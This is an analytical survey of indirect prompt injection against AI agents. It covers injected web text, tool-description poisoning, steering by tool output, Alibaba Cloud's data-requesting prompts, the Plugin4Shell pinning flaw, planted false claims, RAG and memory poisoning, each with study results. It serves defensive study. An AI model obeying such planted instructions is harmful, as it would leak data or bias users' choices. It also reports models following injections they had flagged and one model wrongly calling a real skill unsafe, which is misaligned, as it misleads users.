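Many people who inject instructions into web pages don't hide them. In Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), the most common method was plain visible text, at 37.8%. One such instruction was in a page footer, which few visitors read. The 37.8% figure doesn't fit well with the 87% that Khodayari and colleagues found hidden, but the two teams used different samples. Unit 42 used its own detection data and did not publish the totals behind its percentages.

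Hidden text can affect a model only if the assistant's software passes it on, and software differs in how much it passes on. About half of the instructions in the larger collection are in headers, so they don't reach an assistant that receives only the words of a page. To test how format matters, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages in four formats, containing 100 different injected prompts, and had the models summarise them.

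| What the model received | Summaries in which it followed the injected instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as drawn | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the riskiest format because it lacks the markup that shows a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like any other on the page. The rates for the two longest formats are low partly because those pages often exceeded what a model could take in, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an instruction either. Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. The closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

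The models in this test only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action. They do suggest that most injected instructions now on the web are weak. Most website owners who add them seem to paste in a stock phrase rather than refine an attack against a particular model, as Gray Swan's contestants did.

### How much of it is on the web

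In April 2026, Google's *AI threats in the wild*, by Brunner, Liu and Pande, described a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The team looked for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the later steps because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

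They sorted most of what remained into six groups:

- Pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone of voice.
- Helpful guidance, where a site's owner wants AI summaries to include some context.
- Promotion, where a business wants assistants to recommend it over others.
- Deterrence, which includes a page that lures AI readers to an endless stream of text.
- Attempts to steal data.
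- Attempts to destroy it, for instance by having an agent delete the files on its user's machine.

The instructions in the last two groups were crude, and Google concluded that most were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure suggests growing interest but is almost no help in estimating how likely an assistant is to encounter such a page. The archive also leaves out most social media, because its crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Anyone can post on those sites, so their mix of injected text may well be different.

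Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. After checking every match, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 sites. That is about 8 pages per million, or one site in 87,000. The true numbers must be higher, since the search covered only known phrasings and would miss most text in other languages. A site can also hide an instruction from crawlers and show it only to AI visitors. Still, a random page is unlikely to contain an obvious injection.

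But assistants don't read pages at random, and the instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. About 81% of the instructions came from the site's own operator, who in many cases doesn't want AI systems there. Nearly all the rest were in content that others had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users.

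Over half of the instructions in the full collection were meant to make an AI system produce useless output, most commonly random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. About 1,500, on 139 sites, were meant to manipulate reputations, and these matter most for misinformation. On one site, 540 pages contained instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. Such an instruction can cause harm without a tool call, and the page will often rank well for questions about its subject without any special retrieval text.

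### Cases collected by security companies

Security companies look for dangerous pages, so their collections are better evidence of what harmful pages do than of how common they are. Unit 42 describes twelve cases and, separately, a scam advert for "military" glasses with a fake discount and made-up comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Among the twelve, a betting site impersonating a known brand told assistants it was the only official site, and a spa in Costa Rica asked for positive reviews only. Other pages tried to get agents to donate money, buy running shoes or delete a database.

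Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, but only about 1% of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues collected contained harmful commands. The categories don't match exactly, but a gap this wide is a reason not to treat a security company's percentages as representative of the web.

Forcepoint, another security company, reported ten live pages containing injected prompts in April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had already listed the same site, so adding the two collections together would count it twice. Another page had instructions for assistants to credit its author, suggest hiring him and mention cows repeatedly, so "attack" is a loose term for some of these cases.

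Sewani interprets the use of the same wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions, but no evidence of coordination. Copying is the simpler explanation, because the best-known phrase has been public since 2022 and anyone can paste it into a page. Help Net Security reports in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

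Zscaler's cases come closer to a planned operation. The company documented two campaigns, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service (Infosecurity Magazine, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Both pushed their sites up the search results before relying on hidden instructions. The attackers had recognised the same problem as Chang and colleagues, and solved it with methods spammers have long used on search engines. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* that the fake documentation targeted coding assistants looking for a Python library that was also fake. Few genuine pages would compete for that search.

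### Found on a page, or obeyed by an agent

Because all these searches examine pages, they can show that someone wrote an instruction, but not that an agent read or obeyed it. Sewani writes that all ten cases end in a real-world action, but the evidence is the pages' code, with no record of an agent acting on it. Unit 42 is more careful about the scam advert and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in actual use.

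Zscaler had a better way to check, because the fake documentation requested payment to a cryptocurrency wallet whose transactions are public. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for the requested amount of 0.0012 ether. Those payments could have come from anywhere, so they don't show that an agent paid. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers kept the sum small, at $1 to $5, to stay within an agent's spending limit. Zscaler also tested the scam on several models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which can show that a page would work but not that it has worked on anyone outside the test.

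The evidence for email is firmer, though it also comes from researchers. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant for office software that a security team disclosed in 2025. A single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak proved that a widely used product could retrieve a stranger's text and follow the instructions in it, which none of the web scans proved. It did not show that criminals had used the flaw.

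The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. Lee and colleagues found that an agent often leaves the attacker's task out of its reply, and a user who gets a slanted recommendation has even less reason to suspect anything. Page owners are best placed to know whether agents follow the injected instructions. The collection compiled by Khodayari and colleagues includes 598 honeypot instructions from 18 sites. These ask an AI visitor to reveal itself, for example by contacting a particular address, and the site owners could see in their logs how many agents did so.

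## Injection by the tool or plugin itself

A tool's author can get text to the model reliably, whereas someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that an assistant retrieves it. Once a user connects the tool, the assistant's software gives the model the tool's description, and every call brings back more of the author's text. The author can also change the tool later, when the user has stopped paying attention to it. Anyone who steals the author's account or takes over the project gets the same access.

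### How one tool's description changes the use of another

The formula for the agent's next call left out the tool descriptions. If $m$ tools are connected and $D_j$ is the description of tool $j$, the full version is

$$C_{t+1} = M(D_1, \dots, D_m, T_u, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O_t))$$

The model chooses a tool by comparing all the descriptions at once, so every call depends on the description of every connected tool, including tools the model never calls.

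Suppose the buyer installs a free calculator from Alder Paper that converts reams of paper into kilograms. Along with an explanation of the units, its description includes an instruction for assistants to copy Alder's sales desk on any email to a paper supplier. The next day, the buyer asks the assistant to request prices from Birch Paper. The assistant sends the email with a mail tool from a company the buyer has good reason to trust, and copies Alder. An investigator would later find nothing in the calculator's logs, because it never ran, and only an ordinary email in the mail tool's logs.

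Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated this kind of attack, which they called tool poisoning, in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Their first example was a tool for adding two numbers, whose description also told the model to read private files and pass their contents as an extra input. The coding assistant Cursor did so when a user asked for a sum. In the second example, the user had connected a working mail tool and a malicious server. A tool description on the malicious server made the model send emails to the researchers, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs wrote the malicious tools itself and tried them on very few systems, so the demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

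*MCPTox* (August 2025), by Zhiqiang Wang, Gao and colleagues, tested how often models follow malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, wrote 1,312 test cases with poisoned descriptions, and ran them on 20 models. In these tests the poisoned tool does nothing itself, but its description leads the model to misuse a legitimate tool. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, carrying out the attacker's task in 72.8% of cases. More capable models often did worse than less capable ones, which the researchers attribute to their being better at following instructions. Outright refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases.

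All 20 models are now old, and Gray Swan's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that the best current models resist planted instructions far better. But this resistance may not extend fully to tool descriptions. Developers train models to treat tool output as data, whereas a description is supposed to give instructions, such as when to use the tool and what to put in each field, and a model couldn't use the tool if it ignored them. Software also usually places descriptions at the start of the context window, near the developer's own instructions.

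Agents also load skills as instructions. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports that Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 malicious skill files in August 2026 and succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

### Getting the model to pick a particular tool

A tool's author may only want the model to choose that tool over a rival's. Being chosen can bring in paying customers, and it also gives the author the user's data and a chance to return text to the model.

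In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih and colleagues gave models a choice between tools that did the same job but had different descriptions. They edited one description, for example by claiming that the tool was the most effective available or was actively maintained. With the right combination of edits, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used that tool more than ten times as often as the one with the original description. The edits didn't change how the tools performed, and a model that sees only descriptions can't check such claims.

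It is hard to say whether a tool description that promotes the tool counts as prompt injection. "The most effective tool for this purpose" reads like advertising, which is not usually considered an attack. An instruction to call the tool whenever possible is closer to one. Both can shift the model's choice of tool, but a filter that looks for instructions will miss the advertising claim.

When an agent has access to hundreds of tools, its software often first makes a shortlist using the kind of similarity search used to find documents. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote tool descriptions in two parts. One part gets the tool onto the shortlist and the other gets the model to select it, much like the two-part documents that Chang and colleagues planted in search collections. The method works without access to the target model or the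 other tools' descriptions. Shi and colleagues found several defences insufficient, including the StruQ training method and detectors for unnatural text.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) point out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that even honest plugin authors have a reason to write manipulative descriptions. Each author gains by doing so, whatever the others do. If they all do it, the advantages cancel out and the model has worse information to choose from. Plugin marketplaces could end up like search results full of pages written for the ranking algorithm.

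The security company SentinelOne warns in *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* that a plugin's instructions can influence which outside code packages Claude Code installs in a project, without the user realizing that a choice is being made.

### A provider that steers the recommendation

A tool's provider can also inject instructions through the output the tool returns after each call. Suppose the assistant asks a catalogue service for paper suppliers. Alder, one of the suppliers, writes its own catalogue entry and can include text addressed to the assistant. Alder doesn't know what this buyer cares about, but the assistant can tell from the buyer's notes.

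Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested what a provider can achieve with this arrangement when the agent is proactive, meaning it offers suggestions without being asked each time. In each test, the agent could propose one of three products or services, and the user accepted or declined. The attacker controlled only the text attached to one of the three, the target, and could not change the facts about any of them or read anything about the user.

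The injected text contained general directions of three kinds:

- Keep the target at the centre of the comparison.
- Connect the user's private information to features that the target really has.
- Offer help with the next step, such as preparing a setup checklist.

The provider could use the same text on any user because the agent filled in the personal details. Every fact in the resulting pitch could be true. The agent needed no extra permissions, and no private data went to the provider.

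The researchers wrote 36 kinds of task, in areas such as shopping, travel and research software, and kept 24 for the final test. Each had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, with the target better than its rivals, about as good, or worse, making 144 trials per condition. The target always met the user's basic requirements, so the study does not show that an agent can sell people something useless to them.

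OpenAI's GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, took turns simulating the user. The researchers used three existing test environments. PARE gives the agent access to the user's notes, TGL first determines whether the agent should speak, and ProPerSim automatically supplies the agent with memories about the user. The figures below are averages over the six simulated users.

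| Environment | Agent recommended the target, neutral text | With the injected text | User accepted the target, neutral text | With the injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Acceptance rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user, but the three parts of the attack contributed very unequally. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, instructions to focus on the target raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the use of private information raised it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead of private information lowered it to 34.0%, although the agent then recommended the target almost every time. With all three parts, acceptance reached 88.2%.

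A follow-up test separated the effect of the personal argument from that of the pitch's length. The researchers took 43 pairs of proposals from the PARE runs and showed them to simulated users again. Proposals that focused only on the target averaged 446 words, and the users accepted 55.8% of them. Expanding these proposals to 970 words raised acceptance only to 60.5%. The users accepted 90.7% of the proposals that also used the buyer's private information correctly, at 338 words. When the researchers matched the product to the wrong requirements, the users rejected every proposal.

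The gain of 77 percentage points in PARE probably overstates the effect of the provider's steering. With neutral text, the agent hardly ever linked the user's notes to the target, so its proposals were impersonal and the simulated users rejected most of them. With GPT-5 as the user, 36% accepted one of the three options when the text was neutral, and 90% did when it was injected. The attack took some acceptances away from the rivals, but most of the increase came from users who would otherwise have chosen nothing. An agent that personalised its advice fairly across all three options might have persuaded many of them too. ProPerSim, where the gain was 34 points, is a fairer comparison because the agent used the user's information from the start.

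Wang and colleagues also tested longer conversations, using 25 tasks in which the provider wanted the user to do something like join an event or take on unpaid work. The agent supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of the conversations, compared with 32% without the attack. Full acceptance rose from two conversations to six. A model played the customer, so the study doesn't show whether real people would be more or less suspicious. Checking an agent's tool calls would miss this attack, because the agent can make a recommendation without a forbidden call.

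### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

The provider doesn't have to be a criminal or an unknown company. In early December 2026, a developer using the name ZengLeiPro reported on the Chinese forum V2EX that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions written for AI agents. As The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts, an agent had been making ordinary queries for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail. Some of the failed calls returned a block of English text that asked the agent for:

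- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the user's code
- its public internet address and details of where it was running
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent the text, calling it a security measure. By its account, a high rate of calls from an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse rule that blocked the calls and returned a prompt asking about the environment. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use and said it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

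The developer objected that the queries needed none of this information. The company's explanation also doesn't fit all the evidence. When the developer repeated the test, a single request brought back the prompt, provided it carried the official tool's exact identifier. The earlier hour of heavy use might have affected the account, but Alibaba Cloud has not explained the result.

A company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a bot is abusing its service, but Alibaba Cloud could have slowed down its paying customers' accounts or contacted the account owners. Instead, it put the request where a customer's software would read it but the customer probably wouldn't. The last item on the list might have included a firm's confidential instructions to its agent.

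The developer checked that the responses came through a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and reproduced them with other software. The developer ran these checks on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement confirms where the text came from. The developer did not supply the data, The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had sent it, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

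Software normally uses a certificate to check that it is connected to the right company, and here that check worked. But a certificate doesn't show whether the company should be giving the agent orders.

### What a pinned version should guarantee

A tool can change after a user has checked its description and tried it out. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a server that offered a harmless fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced its description with one that instructed the AI model to send out the user's messages through a WhatsApp tool.

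For plugins, the standard protection is pinning. Plugin authors usually keep their code in a repository managed by a program called Git, which stores each version as a commit. Git labels each commit with a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents, so that even a small change in the code produces a different hash. A marketplace can have someone review one version and then record its hash, $p$, in the catalogue. If $h(x)$ is the hash of the code $x$ that arrives, the agent should install it only when

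$$h(x) = p$$

The author can keep changing the repository, but users should keep getting the reviewed version until the marketplace approves another. GitHub advises pinning to make installs "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which can change what a repository delivers.

In *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, researchers at AIR, a company that sells protection for AI agents, reported that four widely used coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The plugin would then run with all the user's permissions.

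The attacker had to control the repository first. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen account and a project that changes hands as the likely ways this happens. This requirement makes the attack harder, but pinning is meant for exactly this situation, since a trustworthy author who keeps control of the repository has no reason to swap the code.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an update could bring in the new code without any action by the user. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default. Automatic updates normally improve security by getting fixes to users quickly, but because the check was missing, they also delivered the attacker's version quickly.

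AIR told the four companies in June 2026, three months before it published. Their responses differed a good deal.

| Agent | Repaired version | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released in June | Anthropic confirmed the repair to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its public record of changes, and AIR verified it in August |
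| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub denied that the flaw affects Copilot |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program for most users and directs them to its successor, Antigravity |

GitHub argues that its own site blocks the trick the attack depends on. AIR replies that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket, where that protection doesn't apply (Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026)). Both claims can be true, in which case only users who install exclusively from GitHub are protected. AIR has the stronger case about the design, because the protection depends on the host, while GitHub promises in its documentation that the pin itself is enough.

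*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as a one-line check that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. Four companies separately omitted this check, which suggests they assumed that they would receive the version they requested.

AIR's claims about the scale of the problem need more caution. It says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but its evidence consists of attacks that its own researchers built. It also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, though it had already reported on people taking over the repositories behind 925 skills, which is also a supply-chain attack. AIR sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected. These concerns don't cast doubt on the flaw itself, which two of the companies repaired.

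Even a correct pin covers only the files in the repository. A plugin can consist of little more than the address of an MCP server on someone else's machine. The reviewer can approve the address, and the pin will keep it from changing. But the server's owner can still rewrite the descriptions and outputs at any time without touching the repository.

### Why approving a tool once is not enough

Most of these attacks begin after the user has agreed to something, such as installing a plugin. That agreement can cover many steps the user has never seen. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins in which a skill runs a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts an MCP server. The user approves none of these steps separately.

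Descriptions are the easiest of the three to inspect in advance because they exist when the user installs the tool, but many applications show the user only a short summary and give the model the full text. Reading one tool's full description wouldn't be enough, since its effect depends on which other tools are connected. For example, a line about email has no effect until the user adds a mail tool, perhaps months later. A user who connects ten tools gives ten approvals, but there are 90 ways one tool's description can interfere with the use of another.

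A tool's outputs don't exist at the time of approval, and a trial run may reveal nothing. Alibaba Cloud's tool worked normally for an hour before the injected prompt appeared. A provider can also return different text to different customers, so one user's good experience is weak evidence of what another will get.

Updates are the one case where software could enforce the user's original decision. An application can store a hash of each tool's description and code, and ask the user to approve the tool again when either changes. This would have caught Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server. But most updates are harmless, and users who have already approved many of them are unlikely to read the next one closely.

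Some applications ask the user to confirm every tool call. This is better timed, because the user sees what the agent is about to do with real data. Cursor asked for confirmation in Invariant Labs' first demonstration, but its window showed the name of the addition tool and hid most of the extra input that contained the private file.

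## How injection biases the information a user receives

Approving each tool call does not protect the user from a biased answer. The attacker only has to change what the user believes, because the user then takes the harmful action themselves, for example by ordering from the wrong supplier.

### Four kinds of bias

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant which paper supplier the firm should use. The assistant searches the web, picks some results to read, compares the suppliers and writes an answer. It may also save a note about the buyer for later conversations. Alder Paper can bias the outcome at each of these steps.

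| Kind of bias | Step at which it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective use of sources | The assistant decides which results to read and rely on | It ignores a trade magazine's test of delivery times and relies on Alder's own page |
| Changed ranking or recommendation | The assistant compares the options | Alder moves from third place to first |
| Wrong summary | The assistant writes up what it has read | The buyer reads that Alder delivers in one day, although Alder's terms promise four |
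| Lasting preference | The assistant saves a note and reads it again in a later conversation | A month later, the assistant recommends Alder for envelopes |

Google's scan found search-promotion text meant to influence which sources are chosen and how they are ranked. Help Net Security lists this text as search engine manipulation.

The buyer can catch a wrong summary by opening the page it describes. The other kinds of bias are harder to check. A ranking of suppliers often has no agreed right answer, and the assistant rarely mentions the sources it passed over. By the time a saved preference has an effect, the injected text that created it is no longer in the conversation.

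### Bias as a change in probability

Alder may really be the best choice, so a single recommendation of Alder proves nothing. The bias towards an option $X$ is the change in the probability that the assistant recommends it when the injected text is present:

$$B_X = P(X \mid \text{injected text}) - P(X \mid \text{no injected text})$$

Suppose a tester asks the buyer's question 200 times with Alder's ordinary page and 200 times with the injected text added. The assistant recommends Alder 50 times in the first set (25%) and 80 times in the second (40%). The estimated bias is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

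$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.09$$

or roughly 6 to 24 points. With only 20 runs in each set and the same percentages, the margin would be 29 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that the text had no effect or even hurt Alder. Either way, the estimate applies only to this question and this model.

All 80 recommendations would count as successes in an attack success rate. If the injected text never turns the assistant away from Alder, 50 of those 80 would have happened without it. A buyer who gets one of the 80 answers can't tell whether the text changed the recommendation.

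### Commands and false claims

Alder can add a line telling AI assistants to recommend Alder. It can also add a line stating that an independent test found its delivery to be the fastest in the region, when no such test took place. As with advertising in a tool description, a filter that looks for commands will miss the second line. Training a model to rank its instructions doesn't help either, because the line contains no instruction. A planted false claim isn't strictly prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injected instructions would let it through, but it reaches the model by the same route and can have the same effect on the buyer.

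In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted search results could make a model recommend a chosen brand. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand to promote in each answer. They replaced either the top result or the top three results of a stored Google search with their own text. They gave each of 13 models every question under six kinds of attack, and once with clean results. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the brand.

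| What the researchers planted | Success, average of 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false claim hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim only in the short description under the search result | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that agree and seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
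| An authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The hidden instruction and the hidden claim are the fairest comparison because they differ only in wording. The instruction worked in 2 of 572 trials and the claim in 14, but 8 of those 14 were on Gemini 3 Flash. This is modest evidence that a claim works better than an instruction when both are hidden. Claims worked far better on visible pages with signs of authority or agreement, and those attacks contained no instructions to the model.

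Adding sources also made the attack more successful. On Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two agreeing pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page or moving the pages up or down the results had almost no effect. People also trust a claim more when several sources support it, which is reasonable if the sources are independent, but here one attacker wrote them all.

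The choice of model mattered even more. Overall, the six attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training, which would help less with questions about a new product. All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

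A suspicious model can also misinform its user. In a side test, the researchers asked models which add-on skill to install for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly said that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. When three planted pages praised an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time.

Some failed attacks still influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the failed attacks that used a chain of citations, the answer moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. A shift that large occurred in 2.5% of the failed attacks that used hidden instructions, which gives a rough idea of how much answers vary regardless of the attack.

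All these figures assume that the attacker has already got the pages into the top search results. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, scored the answers. On a sample of them, a model from another company agreed with it completely.

### Poisoned document collections

An attacker can plant false facts in a company's document collection as well as on the web. PoisonedRAG, published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, was the first systematic attack of this kind. Planting five passages per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time (*Trustworthy RAG*, 2026). But the search passed only five passages to the model, so all five could be planted ones. Korn points out in *Architecture Matters* (2026) that such a test doesn't show how a model handles sources that disagree.

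For each of 921 factual questions, Korn planted one passage among 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. The test included only questions for which an ordinary search also found a passage with the right answer. One version of the planted passage stated a wrong answer in an encyclopedia's style. The other followed CorruptRAG, an attack published in 2025 that is designed to rank high in the search and presents the right answer as outdated.

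GPT-5-mini answered the questions in four systems. The first made a single search and read the top ten passages. The second was an agent that could search any number of times. The third gave each of those ten passages to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. The fourth, a recursive system, had the model write code to examine all the passages from related articles, typically about 2,600. The table covers questions that each system answered correctly when nothing was planted, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

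| System | Gave the attacker's answer: plain false passage, if retrieved | Gave the attacker's answer: crafted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 49.3% (44.9–53.7) | 81.9% (79.3–84.5) |
| Agent with repeated searches | 14.9% (11.9–17.9) | 43.8% (40.5–47.2) |
| Debate | 44.7% (39.4–50.3) | 45.5% (41.3–49.7) |
| Recursive reading | 16.1% (13.6–18.7) | 24.4% (21.6–27.3) |

The plain passage matters most for ordinary companies because writing it takes no skill, and an honest mistake in a staff handbook could have the same effect. The single search retrieved the passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the model answered about half of those incorrectly.

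Searching again helped a lot, probably because the agent came across more passages with the right answer. That protection may depend on the attacker having only one document. Chen and colleagues found that each additional agreeing source made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept a false claim, and an attacker who can upload one file to a shared folder can usually upload more. The recursive system did best, but Korn couldn't tell how much of this was due to its careful reading and how much to the planted passage being one among thousands. The debate system often gave no definite answer even when nothing was planted, so its scores are hard to interpret.

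The systems seldom warned the user that the sources disagreed. With the crafted passage, Korn's automatic judge found that the single search answered correctly and pointed out the conflict in 7.5% of cases, and the debate did so in 21.6%. Human checks suggest that about half of these detections were wrong and that the true rates are lower.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) also used one planted document per question, written as a news update. Each document acknowledges the old answer, gives a made-up reason for the change and attributes the new answer to supposed authorities. Planted documents could influence the answer even when they weren't at the top of the search results. The test covered only small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and 100 questions per dataset, so it is weak evidence of how well frontier models would resist.

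### Rankings and shopping recommendations

Sellers write much of what an assistant reads when it recommends products. Like tool authors who praise their own tools, they can influence its choice without giving it a command. In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that adding a specially constructed string to a product's page made a model more likely to recommend the product. Later studies have mostly used text like that already found in shops.

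ABxLab, a test environment for shopping agents, varies prices, ratings, the order of products and short sales messages. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that ABxLab's creators found large and predictable shifts in what agents chose. Some of those shifts are desirable, since an agent should respond to a lower price, but it should not be swayed by a sales message that adds no information about the product.

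*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of such a message in money. It varies a product's price until the agent is as likely to choose the product with the message as the one without it. Measuring bias only as a change in probability can be misleading, because that change also depends on how the products compare. A message might shift the choice by 40 percentage points between two nearly identical reams of paper and not at all when one costs three times as much, even if the model gives it the same weight in both cases.

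Signs of prestige can have a large effect on what a model recommends. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), models had to pick the best of several research papers. Adding a famous affiliation, such as Google DeepMind or MIT, reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by as much as 32.5%, while changing the order of the papers reduced it by only one point. Claims of authority, marketing language and apparent popularity also affected the models' choices in online shopping.

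*ANTIDOTE* (2026) deals with repeated customer reviews that can distort an agent's ranking even though they contain no facts about the product. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that repeating a source has little effect. The difference may be because repeated reviews look like the opinions of many customers, whereas copies of one institution's page clearly come from a single source.

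Labelling adverts may not solve the problem. Allouah and colleagues found in 2025 that AI shopping agents penalised products with a "sponsored" tag (*Advertising to Agents*, 2026). This penalty protects users from labelled adverts, but it gives sellers a reason to put their promotion in the product description, where it isn't labelled as an advert.

### Preferences planted in memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and read them again in later conversations. Memory poisoning means getting false facts or instructions into that store. For it to have an effect, the assistant must save the planted memory, retrieve it later and use it:

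$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to summarize an Alder brochure, and text in the brochure gets it to save a note that the buyer prefers Alder. Weeks later, the buyer asks where to order envelopes. The assistant retrieves the note and recommends Alder, as it should if the preference were real.

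*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps with 700 combinations of a document and a memory to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the planted memory in up to 99.8% of trials and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted much better, saving only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change what an agent does.

The researchers then started new conversations without the original document. When an agent retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model. For memories meant to change preferences, beliefs or style, the researchers estimated that the whole attack would succeed 41 to 74% of the time in systems where separate software manages the memory. They had tuned the planting text with an automated search, so a crude attempt would probably do worse.

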